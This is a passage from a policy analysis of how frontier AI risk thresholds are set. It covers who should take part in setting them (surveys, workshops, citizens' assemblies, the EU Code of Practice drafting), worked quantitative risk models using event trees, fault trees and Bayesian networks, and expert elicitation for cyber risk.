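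Private-sector respondents leaned against using training compute to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it (0.79). They also leaned against separate thresholds for models with openly available weights (−0.42, compared with 0.52) and against deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08, compared with 0.70). Both groups thought that a company should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, but private-sector support was much weaker (0.50, compared with 1.33). Private-sector respondents were also less inclined to think that the limitations of current model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (0.67, compared with 1.46).

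Self-interest seems to explain some of these gaps, since most of the measures would bring companies more outside attention. The gaps could also reflect experience of running the evaluations. The evidence for them is weak. Private-sector respondents made up 21.6% of the sample, or at most 36 people, and the gap on telling a public body could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 1.35 points. With 98 statements to compare, chance alone would produce a few apparent gaps.

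More fundamentally, Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked respondents whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that the survey may have suggested they are. Four participants found the format unsuited to people who rejected its assumptions. The sample was also unrepresentative of the people at risk. Nearly half the respondents lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and 64.7% were men. The respondents were experts, a quarter of them academics, and they rated input from academic institutions highest and input from the public lowest. The results are good evidence of what AI policy specialists thought in late 2024, but they only weakly support conclusions about who should set thresholds.

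### Surveys and written consultations

An expert survey is cheap and reaches many people at once. Specialists rate a list of statements, and their ratings show where they agree and whether opinion differs between groups. The ratings reveal much less about the reasons for those opinions, and respondents never have to answer each other's objections. Wording can also distort the results. In one survey, the organisers took "future-proof" to mean that thresholds should be updated often, but acknowledged that others could read it as meaning that thresholds should survive changes in technology. The statement's average rating of 1.47 may therefore combine support for two nearly opposite ideas.

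Surveys of the general public do better at reaching the people who bear the risk. In a survey of 933 Australians reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation, which Noetel puts at a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. Yet only half refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Up to half may have accepted odds far worse than an airline's when the question included a large benefit.

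The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since respondents may want aviation-level safety in ordinary products and still accept more risk for an enormous benefit. But a regulator could not derive a single limit from them, or from the finding that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. That question assumed the delay would work, which no government could guarantee. The survey does show fairly clearly that many Australians would give up a good deal of speed for safety, which is useful to know when a developer claims that the public wants faster releases.

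Other polls ask about rules rather than levels of risk. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the United States in June and found that majorities in both parties supported mandatory safety standards and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A government could cite these results as a mandate to regulate, but it would still have to choose the threshold.

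A written consultation lets people raise points that the organisers did not think of. Schuett and colleagues ran one alongside their expert survey, from 26 July to 1 October 2024. Anyone could answer six open questions on the OECD's AI website. Forty-five people did, and at least three of them also took the survey. Respondents considered more than the model itself. Fourteen suggested thresholds based on where people use a system or how many people it reaches, and 11 suggested its degree of autonomy. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation.

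The 45 respondents probably don't represent the wider public. They recommended 79 publications and other resources, including 37 academic papers. The six questions covered matters such as whether compute thresholds are appropriate, but none covered how much risk people would accept. An open invitation usually attracts people who already follow the subject or whose employer pays them to reply, so organisers who want other views need to seek them out.

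Governments can also collect comments and do little with them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares formal consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia and concludes that policymakers "are not really listening". It observes that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders, many of whom work for or have links to major AI suppliers.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran a more demanding process for its reactor safety goals. It held two public workshops in 1981, published a draft in 1982 for written comments and four public meetings, tested the goals for two years from 1983 and published the final policy in 1986. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a plant already face from other causes. The draft also contained numbers, so people who thought the limit too strict or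 too lax could dispute a specific figure, though the commissioners still made the decision. A similar exercise for AI would need a draft limit specific enough for people to disagree with, and most companies have not published one.

### Workshops and standing panels

The organisers of a closed workshop choose a few dozen people, who can question one another and speak more frankly than they would in public. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit ran the Paris session at the AI Action Summit this way. People from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU's AI Office, and two non-profits, SaferAI and Humane Intelligence, joined the nuclear and aviation representatives.

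According to the OECD's account of the discussion, participants considered which dangers should have thresholds. Some warned that developers' focus on the same few dangers could be groupthink, because people rank risks according to their own expertise, influence and values. These participants wanted developers to reassess the list regularly against a broad range of possible harms. Participants also called for continuing engagement with civil society and the public, because any limit rests partly on value judgements.

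The warning about groupthink also applies to the workshop. All the organisations named in the account have a professional interest in AI or in risk, and it is not clear that people with other worries attended. The account attributes its points only to "participants", so readers cannot tell whether a developer or one of its critics made them. That anonymity was probably necessary for frank discussion, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether interests shaped the result.

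Workshops can lend a document more authority than participants intended. Raman and colleagues drew on a roundtable in Berkeley in November 2024 and an online workshop that December, with people from academia, industry, civil society and government. They state that participants do not necessarily endorse the recommendations, so the attendance list is evidence of who commented but doesn't show that they agreed.

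Because a standing panel meets over months or years, its members can learn the subject, compare successive models and notice when a company quietly changes a definition. The best-known example in AI is the International AI Safety Report. Independent experts write it, and countries appoint representatives to an expert advisory panel. Two updates followed the January 2025 edition. The *Second key update* (2025), reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, describes the purpose as synthesising scientific evidence and states that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

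It is sensible to separate assessing what models can do from deciding how to regulate them, because governments that disagree about regulation can still accept a common assessment. But the panels that Schuett's respondents wanted would also have to choose a limit, which would make their membership a political matter. A panel dominated by developers might tolerate more risk than one dominated by civil society, even if both read the same evidence. Members who serve for a long time also come to depend on companies for access, information and perhaps their next job.

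### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly tries to combine the representativeness of a poll with the time for thought that a panel allows. As *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains, organisers invite a random sample of the population and hold a lottery among those who accept. They balance the group by characteristics such as gender, ethnic origin and social class, so that it resembles the population. Members learn about the subject, hear from people with different positions, discuss the choices among themselves and make recommendations. The smallest versions, often called citizens' councils, may have only 15 members meeting for a day or two. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) cites an OECD report that documented hundreds of assemblies and similar bodies around the world, some of which have proposed legislation.

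In 2024 Germany held an assembly on disinformation, whose members also used input from thousands of people online. Disinformation is a related subject, and the format could also work for AI thresholds if the organisers chose the question well. Members could work on the frequency–fatality diagram described in the previous section, rather than on whether a model "provides meaningful uplift", which would waste their time. After hearing from biologists, security specialists and developers, they could discuss how much rarer the largest accidents should be than smaller ones, and whether large medical benefits should change the answer. Specialists would then have to translate the result into a level of capability.

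Assemblies also have weaknesses. Many people decline the invitation, and those who accept may be more interested in politics than those who decline, even among people of the same age and income. Whoever chooses the speakers and writes the briefing papers has considerable influence over members who are new to the subject. Assemblies also take months to organise, and AI develops quickly, so they are better suited to deciding a tolerance for risk, which should change slowly, than to approving a particular model.

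### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was the largest attempt so far to bring many groups into rule-making for frontier AI. The code is a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The EU's AI Office held a written consultation that drew almost 430 submissions, according to EU Reporter's *Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice takes place*. People and organisations that wanted to take part in the drafting had to sign up by 25 August 2024, and nearly 1,000 attended the opening online meeting on 30 September, as the European Commission reported. They included AI developers, companies that build on their models, academics, independent experts and civil society groups.

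Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission wrote the drafts. The participants divided into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the most serious ("systemic") risks: how to assess them, how to reduce them technically and how companies should govern them. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that each group expected to meet three times. Participants could comment on successive drafts, and the experts decided what to change.

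Developers could also contribute through a separate workshop, which the AI Office held on 23 October 2024, before the first draft. Its rules barred participants from attributing remarks to individuals, and the European Commission promised high-level minutes to the others involved in the drafting process. The Commission says it based the first draft on the written consultation and this workshop. After the third draft, it offered dedicated workshops to developers and to member states, and the expert chairs planned further discussions to which they would invite civil society organisations and companies that use the models.

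Critics thought this gave developers too much influence. In April 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had used "structural advantages" to weaken the rules. The European Writers' Council, one of the participating organisations, also called the process flawed and favourable to industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion.

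Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported in June that the same two campaign groups were also taking the Commission to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. This is an allegation, not a finding, but the case shows that it is not enough to look only at who formally takes part, because those who summarise comments and prepare options can shape a text without having a vote.

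Companies made the opposite complaint. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, argued that the third draft went beyond what the AI Act requires and that the drafting process conflicted with European procedural law. If so, wide participation may have added to the problem, because a thousand stakeholders have no authority to create obligations that the legislature did not.

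The imbalance was partly deliberate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act itself gives developers the leading role in drafting the Code and others a supporting one. A practical reason is that the Code is useful only if companies sign it. This also gave companies leverage, because each could refuse to sign a text it disliked. The final version appeared in July 2025 after nine months. By the time *Regulating AI Agents* was written, 24 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed it, and Meta had refused.

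Outsiders can't easily judge how much the developers' access changed the text. A weaker clause in a later draft might result from lobbying, a good technical argument or a legal correction. To tell these apart, a reader would need the comments on each clause and the drafters' reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The number of participants is little guide to whose comments influenced the draft.

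### Whom developers consult

Developers consult outsiders almost entirely to identify dangers and work out how they might arise. The Frontier Model Forum describes interviews and surveys of specialists, workshops that bring AI researchers together with biosecurity and cybersecurity experts, and tabletop exercises in which people act out how an attack might unfold. Companies also commission outside studies, work with universities and exchange information with each other. This improves the factual basis for a threshold, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

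The Frontier Model Forum argues that countries generally recognise these dangers, whereas cultural differences shape how people perceive many other risks from AI. Broad participation may therefore matter less for these dangers than for others. Wide recognition is a fair reason for putting biological weapons on the list, but it does not settle what level of risk is acceptable. People who all regard an engineered pandemic as intolerable can still disagree about whether to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of one in exchange for better medicine.

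Developers' published policies commit them to very little consultation on how much risk to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of 12 companies by the non-profit SaferAI, found that none documented a process for setting its risk tolerance. Almost all scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind received 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums. Outsiders had a slightly larger role in checking safeguards against misuse, but only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described an external process, and both could choose whether to use it. None of the 12 committed to not interfering with external evaluators' findings.

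The scores, first published in December 2025, measure written commitments. Several companies have revised their policies since then, and a company may consult more widely than its policy requires. But if it doesn't document a consultation, outsiders have no way to insist on another.

Outside specialists can change what a developer believes, but they generally cannot lower a limit that management prefers to keep. A biologist might show that a test misses an important step, or a security researcher might get past a filter the company trusted. If the company accepts the evidence, it may revise a risk model or delay a release. Outsiders can also publish comparisons, as SaferAI does, and companies have some reason to respond if a poor score would hurt recruitment or relations with regulators.

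### Objections to wider participation

Some of Schuett's respondents cautioned that the public, including the people most at risk, often lack the technical knowledge to contribute meaningfully. This is correct for questions of fact, such as whether a model can design a virus, but it is a weaker objection for questions of acceptable risk. Patients decide whether to have an operation without knowing how to perform it, provided that someone explains the odds and the alternatives. If many skilled machine-learning researchers know little about AI safety, specialists need explanations too.

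A stronger version of the objection is that people struggle with very small probabilities and can give different answers when a question is worded differently, as the Australian survey suggests. Experts may do no better on questions about values, but a regulator still needs an answer stable enough to use. Time and discussion can help, which is the main argument for an assembly over a poll. Secrecy need not exclude citizens, because they can say what chance of a thousand deaths they would tolerate without knowing the details of a weapon. They can set the limit on harm while people with security clearance assess how that harm could come about.

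Critics of panels worry about capture, in which a company or industry gains control of the body meant to restrain it. Companies know more than the other members and can pay people to attend every meeting. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that campaigns against corporate power, puts spending on EU lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that civil society groups have become isolated as companies and governments withdraw from joint discussions, and that this has weakened the groups' advocacy.

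Excluding developers would deprive the panel of test results and cost estimates that only they have. It would be better to let them give evidence but not vote, which also fits the survey, where respondents strongly supported company input and strongly opposed company control. Public money for civil society members would narrow the gap in staff. All members should declare their interests, since authors' organisations want strong copyright rules and academics may depend on company grants. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it, because the panel can still be misled by what a developer leaves out of its data.

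A panel can also hold hearings without having any real influence on the decision. The usual remedy is to give it binding powers, but a government may reasonably be unwilling to let an unelected body stop a release. A weaker rule would still make a considerable difference if it required the company or regulator to publish its proposed limit before deciding, answer the panel's objections in writing and explain any departure from its advice. Outsiders could then check whether participation had ever changed a threshold.

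## Working back from harm to a level of capability

Koessler and colleagues describe how a developer or regulator can work backwards from a chosen risk limit to a capability threshold. The developer or regulator first states the limit, including which harms it covers, where and over what period. It then builds a risk model of how an AI system could contribute to those harms, and looks for the lowest level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. It can use the same risk model to identify which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

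### A worked example

Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt a costly fraud once a year. A group has to get through three stages, and succeeds at the first with probability 0.5, at the second with probability q and at the third with probability 0.2. Each successful fraud costs its victims $50 million. All the figures are hypothetical. The expected loss in a year is:

200 × 0.5 × q × 0.2 × $50 million = $1,000 million × q

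Today q is 0.1, so on average two frauds succeed each year and the expected loss is $100 million. If the regulator will accept at most another $100 million of expected loss from AI, the total can rise to $200 million, which it reaches when q is 0.2. The threshold is therefore the level of AI capability that would double the groups' success rate at the second stage.

Because q describes how well the criminals do, the developer still has to work out what an AI system must be able to do to raise q to 0.2. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes ranking a set of test tasks by difficulty and having experts estimate a probability such as q for an AI system that can manage tasks up to a given difficulty but no harder. Suppose they estimate that q would be 0.18 with a system that can just manage task D, and 0.26 with one that can also manage the harder task E. The expected loss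 would be $180 million with the first system, which is within the limit, and $260 million with the second, so the threshold lies somewhere between the two tasks.

The calculation also gives a target for safeguards. If a new system would raise q to 0.3 for any group that could use it freely, the expected loss would be $300 million. If filters and account checks kept half the groups from getting that help, the average q would be 0.2 and the expected loss would fall to the limit. The developer would need safeguards at least that effective before releasing the system.

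The calculation so far assumes that AI changes only q, but AI may also make the fraud cheaper to attempt. If the number of attempts rises to 300, the expected loss becomes $1,500 million × q, which reaches $200 million when q is about 0.13. Even if q stayed at 0.1, the loss would be $150 million, so the extra attempts alone would use up half the allowance.

| Assumption | Expected loss today | Total loss allowed | q at which the limit is reached |
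|---|---|---|---|
| 200 attempts a year | $100 million | $200 million | 0.20 |
| AI raises attempts to 300 | $100 million | $200 million | 0.13 |
| Ten more attempts for each percentage point added to q | $100 million | $200 million | 0.16 |
| Better policing cuts attempts to 100 | $100 million | $200 million | 0.40 |
| One success in 100 costs $5 billion, not $50 million | $199 million | $299 million | 0.15 |

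The threshold depends as much on what people assume about criminals, police and victims as on the AI system. Two teams could test the same system, agree about its abilities and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold, because one expected criminals to make 200 attempts and the other expected 300.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could both attract more attackers and let each of them work faster. The paper acknowledges that it does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people would presumably attempt a crime that had become more likely to succeed. Adding this link, as in the third row of the table, lowers the threshold from 0.20 to 0.16. The method also probably underestimates total harm when a few events cause most of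 it, as in the last row, and the paper recommends modelling those events separately.

Published estimates for cyberattacks also suggest that the attackers' behaviour matters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied this method to several kinds of attack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that it found increased risk across attack types, but for different reasons. In some scenarios AI made attackers more capable, while in others it let them attack more often or brought in people who had lacked the skill. A threshold based only on the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do would suit the first kind of scenario much better than the others.

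### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

The fraud is a single chain of stages, but most routes to harm branch. An event tree starts from one event and traces its possible consequences. For the fraud, that event is an attempt. Half the attempts fail at the first stage, nine-tenths of the rest at the second, and four-fifths of the remainder at the third, so one attempt in 100 succeeds. The tree can also include partial outcomes, such as a group stealing personal data but never getting the money.

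A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. Analysts join the causes with AND where all are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. AND joins the three stages of the fraud, so their probabilities multiply. The first stage might have two routes joined by OR. If each works 30% of the time, independently of the other, both fail 49% of the time and at least one works 51% of the time. Analysts can trace the tree to find the smallest combinations of causes that produce the harm, and therefore the points where one safeguard would block several routes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use both kinds of tree on a large scale.

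A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables influence which. Each node has a set of possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Unlike a simple chain, the network can show that one cause affects several stages.

Suppose half the groups are skilled and succeed 18% of the time at the second stage and 36% at the third, while the other half succeed only 2% and 4% of the time. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.2. But nearly all the groups that get through the second stage are skilled, so they do much better than average at the third. The expected loss is therefore $164 million, whereas multiplying the averages gives $100 million. Multiplying still gives the correct loss if the third-stage figure is the success rate among groups that have reached that stage,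 which is how *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* defines it.

AI can create the same kind of link, because a system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. Correcting this quickly becomes laborious, because analysts would need evidence about every pair of parameters that might be linked. Five parameters form ten pairs, and ten parameters form 45. Analysts may also add more uncertainty than they remove, which is a good reason to keep a risk model small.

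Analysts can also update a Bayesian network when evidence arrives. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a new AI system would substantially help with the second stage of the fraud, raising q to 0.25, and a 70% chance that q would stay at 0.1. Their average estimate of q is 0.145. They then run a test that a helpful system would pass 80% of the time and an unhelpful one 20% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is helpful rises to 63% and the estimate of q rises to about 0.195. The expected added loss rises from $45 million to about $95 million, just under the limit. A rule based only on the test would have recorded a pass, without showing how close the expected loss was to the limit or how much that estimate depended on the initial 30%.

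Whichever diagram analysts use, they must decide how finely to divide the stages. Smaller steps are easier to match to particular tests and show where a safeguard would help most. But specialists can often judge whether a capable group would get through a whole stage, drawing on experience of routes nobody has written down. When they estimate narrow steps, they may each imagine a different method, and the combined figure may not correspond to any attack that could happen.

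### A Bayesian network for cyber thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks to set and monitor thresholds. They first examined the cyber thresholds in developers' frameworks, most of which date from 2025 and several of which have since been revised.

Jackson and colleagues object that the thresholds are yes-or-no limits without probabilities. A system just short of the described ability counts as safe and one just past it as risky, although the risk may be almost the same. The thresholds also use terms that are open to interpretation, such as "material uplift" (Amazon), "meaningful uplift" (Microsoft) and "sufficient uplift" (Google), without specifying an amount. Most frameworks took existing AI as their baseline, which allows the total risk to rise gradually. It was often unclear whether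 a threshold applied to the AI system by itself or when used by a novice or an expert. A developer that tested only with novices could miss what an expert would achieve.

The paper finds some thresholds that include numbers. Magic, a developer of coding models, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. Meta referred to software flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped this measure. These figures make the thresholds easier to test, but none of them limits risk directly. A tenfold fall in an attacker's costs could lead to a few more attacks or thousands more, and Magic's threshold would be the same in either case.

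Another criticism is that developers concentrate on spectacular new attacks, such as AI breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and neglect how AI could gradually make ordinary crime more effective. Advanced attacks of this kind seem less remote since OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. Still, losses from ordinary fraud could grow a lot before any system reached a threshold written for the most advanced attacks.

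To build a network, Jackson and colleagues start with a written threshold and divide it into variables until each is something people can measure or estimate. They then decide which variables influence which, and fill in the probabilities from tests of AI systems, incident records, research and expert judgement. Where data are scarce, an expert's estimate can count as a number of imaginary cases. For instance, an estimate of 20% might count as two successes in ten cases. If analysts later observe 12 successes in 40 real cases, the combined figure becomes 14 in 50, or 28%. A more confident expert's estimate would count as more imaginary cases, so the same data would change it less.

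Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get information or money. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. It depends on attackers' abilities, such as how convincingly AI writes, and on defences, such as email filters. The paper cites an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. A network that included only the first result would greatly overstate the danger to organisations that used such a detector. The number of recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but the increase alone does not show how much AI contributed.

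A finished network would give the probability that the overall risk was, for example, low, medium, high or intolerable. Analysts could change one input at a time to see which advance in AI would bring the risk closest to the threshold, or which defence would reduce it most. They could also work backwards from an intolerable outcome to the conditions most likely to produce it. But someone would still have to define "intolerable". The paper's sample threshold includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", which is no clearer than the wording it criticises, as Jackson and colleagues partly acknowledge. People would have to decide which states of the network's variables count as dramatic before the network could make such a phrase precise.

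Nobody has validated the network. Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative versions, and they acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into the network's probabilities. They propose that future work check whether the network matches known patterns of attack, omits important variables, and would have predicted a real incident from information available beforehand. Researchers have used Bayesian networks with little data to study ship collisions, ecological damage and chains of accidents at industrial plants. These precedents make the method worth trying, but they do not show that anyone can estimate the probabilities for AI.

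The networks also have practical limits. A node that depends on five others, each with three possible states, needs probabilities for 243 combinations. Standard networks cannot contain loops, so they cannot easily represent a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. Analysts also have to keep revising both the arrows and the numbers, because a new kind of attack may depend on variables that nobody had included.

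### The route most developers take

Most developers do not do this arithmetic. They describe how someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm and identify the ability that would make it possible. In its 2025 framework, for example, Meta aimed to prevent widespread economic damage from fraud. It described a scenario in which an AI system runs a scam from start to finish for much less than criminals would charge for the service. To do this, the system would need to carry out long tasks with software tools unaided. This approach also works back from harm to capability, but it does not estimate how many people would run such scams, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would do.

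Some frameworks specify the attacker's skill. Amazon's cyber threshold concerned moderately skilled attackers, and Microsoft's lower threshold concerned people with low to medium skill. Specifying skill narrows the assumption about who is using the system, but the fraud example also depended on the number of attackers and how often they tried.

Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, as Koessler and colleagues warn, but it can also make one too lax. Without numbers, either kind of threshold could look reasonable to a developer studying the fraud. The developer might notice that the second stage is the hardest and set the threshold at a system that can complete it reliably. If that meant a q of 0.9, the expected loss would already be $900 million when the threshold was reached. If the developer instead set the threshold at any measurable help, it might act when q had risen from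 0.1 to 0.11, which adds only $10 million to the expected loss.

There is still a strong case for the qualitative route. Specialists can often agree on which step stops most attackers even if their estimates of the number of attackers differ by a factor of 100. A developer can base a threshold on that agreement without waiting for data that may never exist. For an engineered pandemic, there is no long record of attempts from which to estimate how many people would try or how often they would succeed. The possible harm is also so large that it may be right to require safeguards as soon as a system could make an attack feasible, and to refine the estimate later.

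The main advantage of the quantitative route is that other people can see and dispute its assumptions. It also makes mistakes easier to discover, because a numerical prediction is much easier to prove wrong than a prediction of "significantly" more damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded damage does not increase, analysts have good reason to re-examine the model.

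This advantage is greatest for harms that happen often enough to count. Police can record frauds each year and compare them with a forecast, but a forecast of a one-in-1,000-year pandemic could look correct for decades even if it were wrong. Developers' frameworks mainly concern such rare catastrophes. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues accept that nobody can yet validate risk models for these events against outcomes, and that records of near misses are poor. Even in cybersecurity, sources differ widely on the damage caused, and records often do not say whether the attacker used AI.

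Other checks provide weaker evidence. Analysts can vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes. If a parameter hardly affects the result, an error in it matters little, but a risk model can be stable and still omit the most important route to harm. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is mildly encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and showed only that he could recognise estimates that looked wrong to him.

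The two routes can be combined. Developers can first draw the stages of a risk model without numbers, which shows where an attack is most likely to fail and where evidence is missing. They can then use broad bands, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, where exact probabilities would be misleading. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a proposal of this kind by Wisakanto and colleagues. Several risk models with different assumptions may also be more useful than one elaborate model. Even if their estimates of annual losses differ, protecting the same stage may help most in all of them, and a developer could act on that.

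When setting a threshold, even rough figures are a useful check on a verbal description. In the fraud example, reasonable assumptions about attempts put the limit on q anywhere from 0.13 to 0.40. More precise tests of the AI system could not settle where in this range the threshold belongs, so the developer should first find out more about the criminals.

### Missing scenarios and combined capabilities

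A risk model can include only the routes to harm that its builders think of. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* looks for these routes systematically by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cybersecurity, this produced 560 combinations, which the researchers reduced by removing implausible ones and favouring those with a historical record. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Cybersecurity has a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, but Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control.

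Scenarios missing from the calculation count as zero risk. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term, an extra probability for unmodelled causes, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets this term to zero for simplicity. This probably makes the estimated risk too low and any threshold derived from it too high. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought such estimates were useful for comparing safeguards but less suitable for setting thresholds, which call for an upper estimate.

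One remedy is to give each scenario only part of the total limit. If the $100 million limit on added loss covers all AI-assisted fraud, and the three-stage fraud accounts for about a quarter of the added risk, its share is $25 million and the threshold falls to a q of 0.125. Koessler and colleagues cite a similar division in US rocket launches, where regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The launch regulators knew which hazards they were dividing the limit between, but no one knows whether the modelled AI scenarios make up a quarter of the risk or a twentieth, so the choice of share is another assumption that can change the threshold substantially.

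*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* justifies its preference for familiar scenarios by arguing that new ones probably make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. This is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, where criminals tend to reuse methods that work. It is less convincing for the most capable AI systems, which worry developers partly because they might make new kinds of attack possible.

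When each ability has its own threshold, a danger that comes from several abilities together can also go undetected. Suppose an AI system raises the groups' chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 at the first stage, from 0.1 to 0.13 at the second and from 0.2 to 0.26 at the third. Alone, the first improvement would add $20 million to the expected loss, and the second and third would add $30 million each. None of these comes near the limit, and they sum to only $80 million. But because the probabilities multiply, the three improvements together raise the expected loss from $100 million to about $203 million, which is over the limit. A threshold that applied only when q reached 0.2 would not have been triggered.

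A developer can deal with this by calculating the combined risk from all the abilities, or by testing whether a system can help someone through the whole sequence. Testing the whole sequence also shows whether the system can pass the results of one stage to the next, which separate tests may miss. But it takes more work, and a failure early in the sequence can hide an ability that would matter later.

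The attackers and defenders will also change after the developer sets the threshold. Banks may learn to stop the fraud at its third stage, or criminals may find a way around the first. If the developer published its assumptions with the threshold, such as 200 attempts a year and a loss of $50 million from each success, police and banks could compare them with what they were seeing. If attempts reached 300, they could tell the developer that the threshold was too high, even if no new AI system had appeared.

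## Using expert judgement where data are missing

Police can count past frauds, but there are no data yet on the attacks that a new AI system might make possible next year. Jackson and colleagues list a threshold from Magic that applies when a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. No developer can test this on a real power grid, so someone has to judge the chance.

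An estimate of an attacker's chance of getting past a defence is harder to check than an election forecast, which anyone can score once the votes are in. The chance is a rate that assumes certain abilities and a certain defence, and one success or failure is compatible with many different rates, as Lorenz and Fritz point out in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining specialists' estimates of such quantities. Nuclear regulators have used it for decades. For a 1990 assessment of five US plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years.

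The need is greatest in biology, where experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

### One elicitation from start to finish

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a language model would raise a criminal group's chance of success at one step of a cyberattack, depending on the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. In the scenario, the group has already used deceptive emails to get into a large company's systems and now has to develop and deploy malware.

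The researchers invited 20 people who knew both cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two more left halfway through. Seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Panels are often this small because few people have the right combination of skills. Organisers can recruit more people by defining expertise loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 participants, of whom 214 completed all three rounds, but two years in a relevant job was enough to qualify. That may be adequate for ranking broad dangers, but it would be a poor qualification for judging whether malware will work.

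Next, the researchers asked participants to estimate the group's chance of creating the malware with a model's help, assuming that a given puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. Participants did this for five puzzles, which the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. The researchers also gave them a baseline of 25% for a group with no model, which professional forecasters had estimated in a separate study.

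For each puzzle, participants had seven and a half minutes to read the material and enter a probability with a short reason. This pilot collected single estimates without ranges. In the fuller procedure described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the same team, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. An expert might give a best guess of 40% and be 80% confident that the true value lies between 30% and 60%. Considering both bounds helps reduce overconfidence. Analysts can then fit a probability distribution to each answer, draw values from the distributions thousands of times, and see how widely the estimated harm varies.

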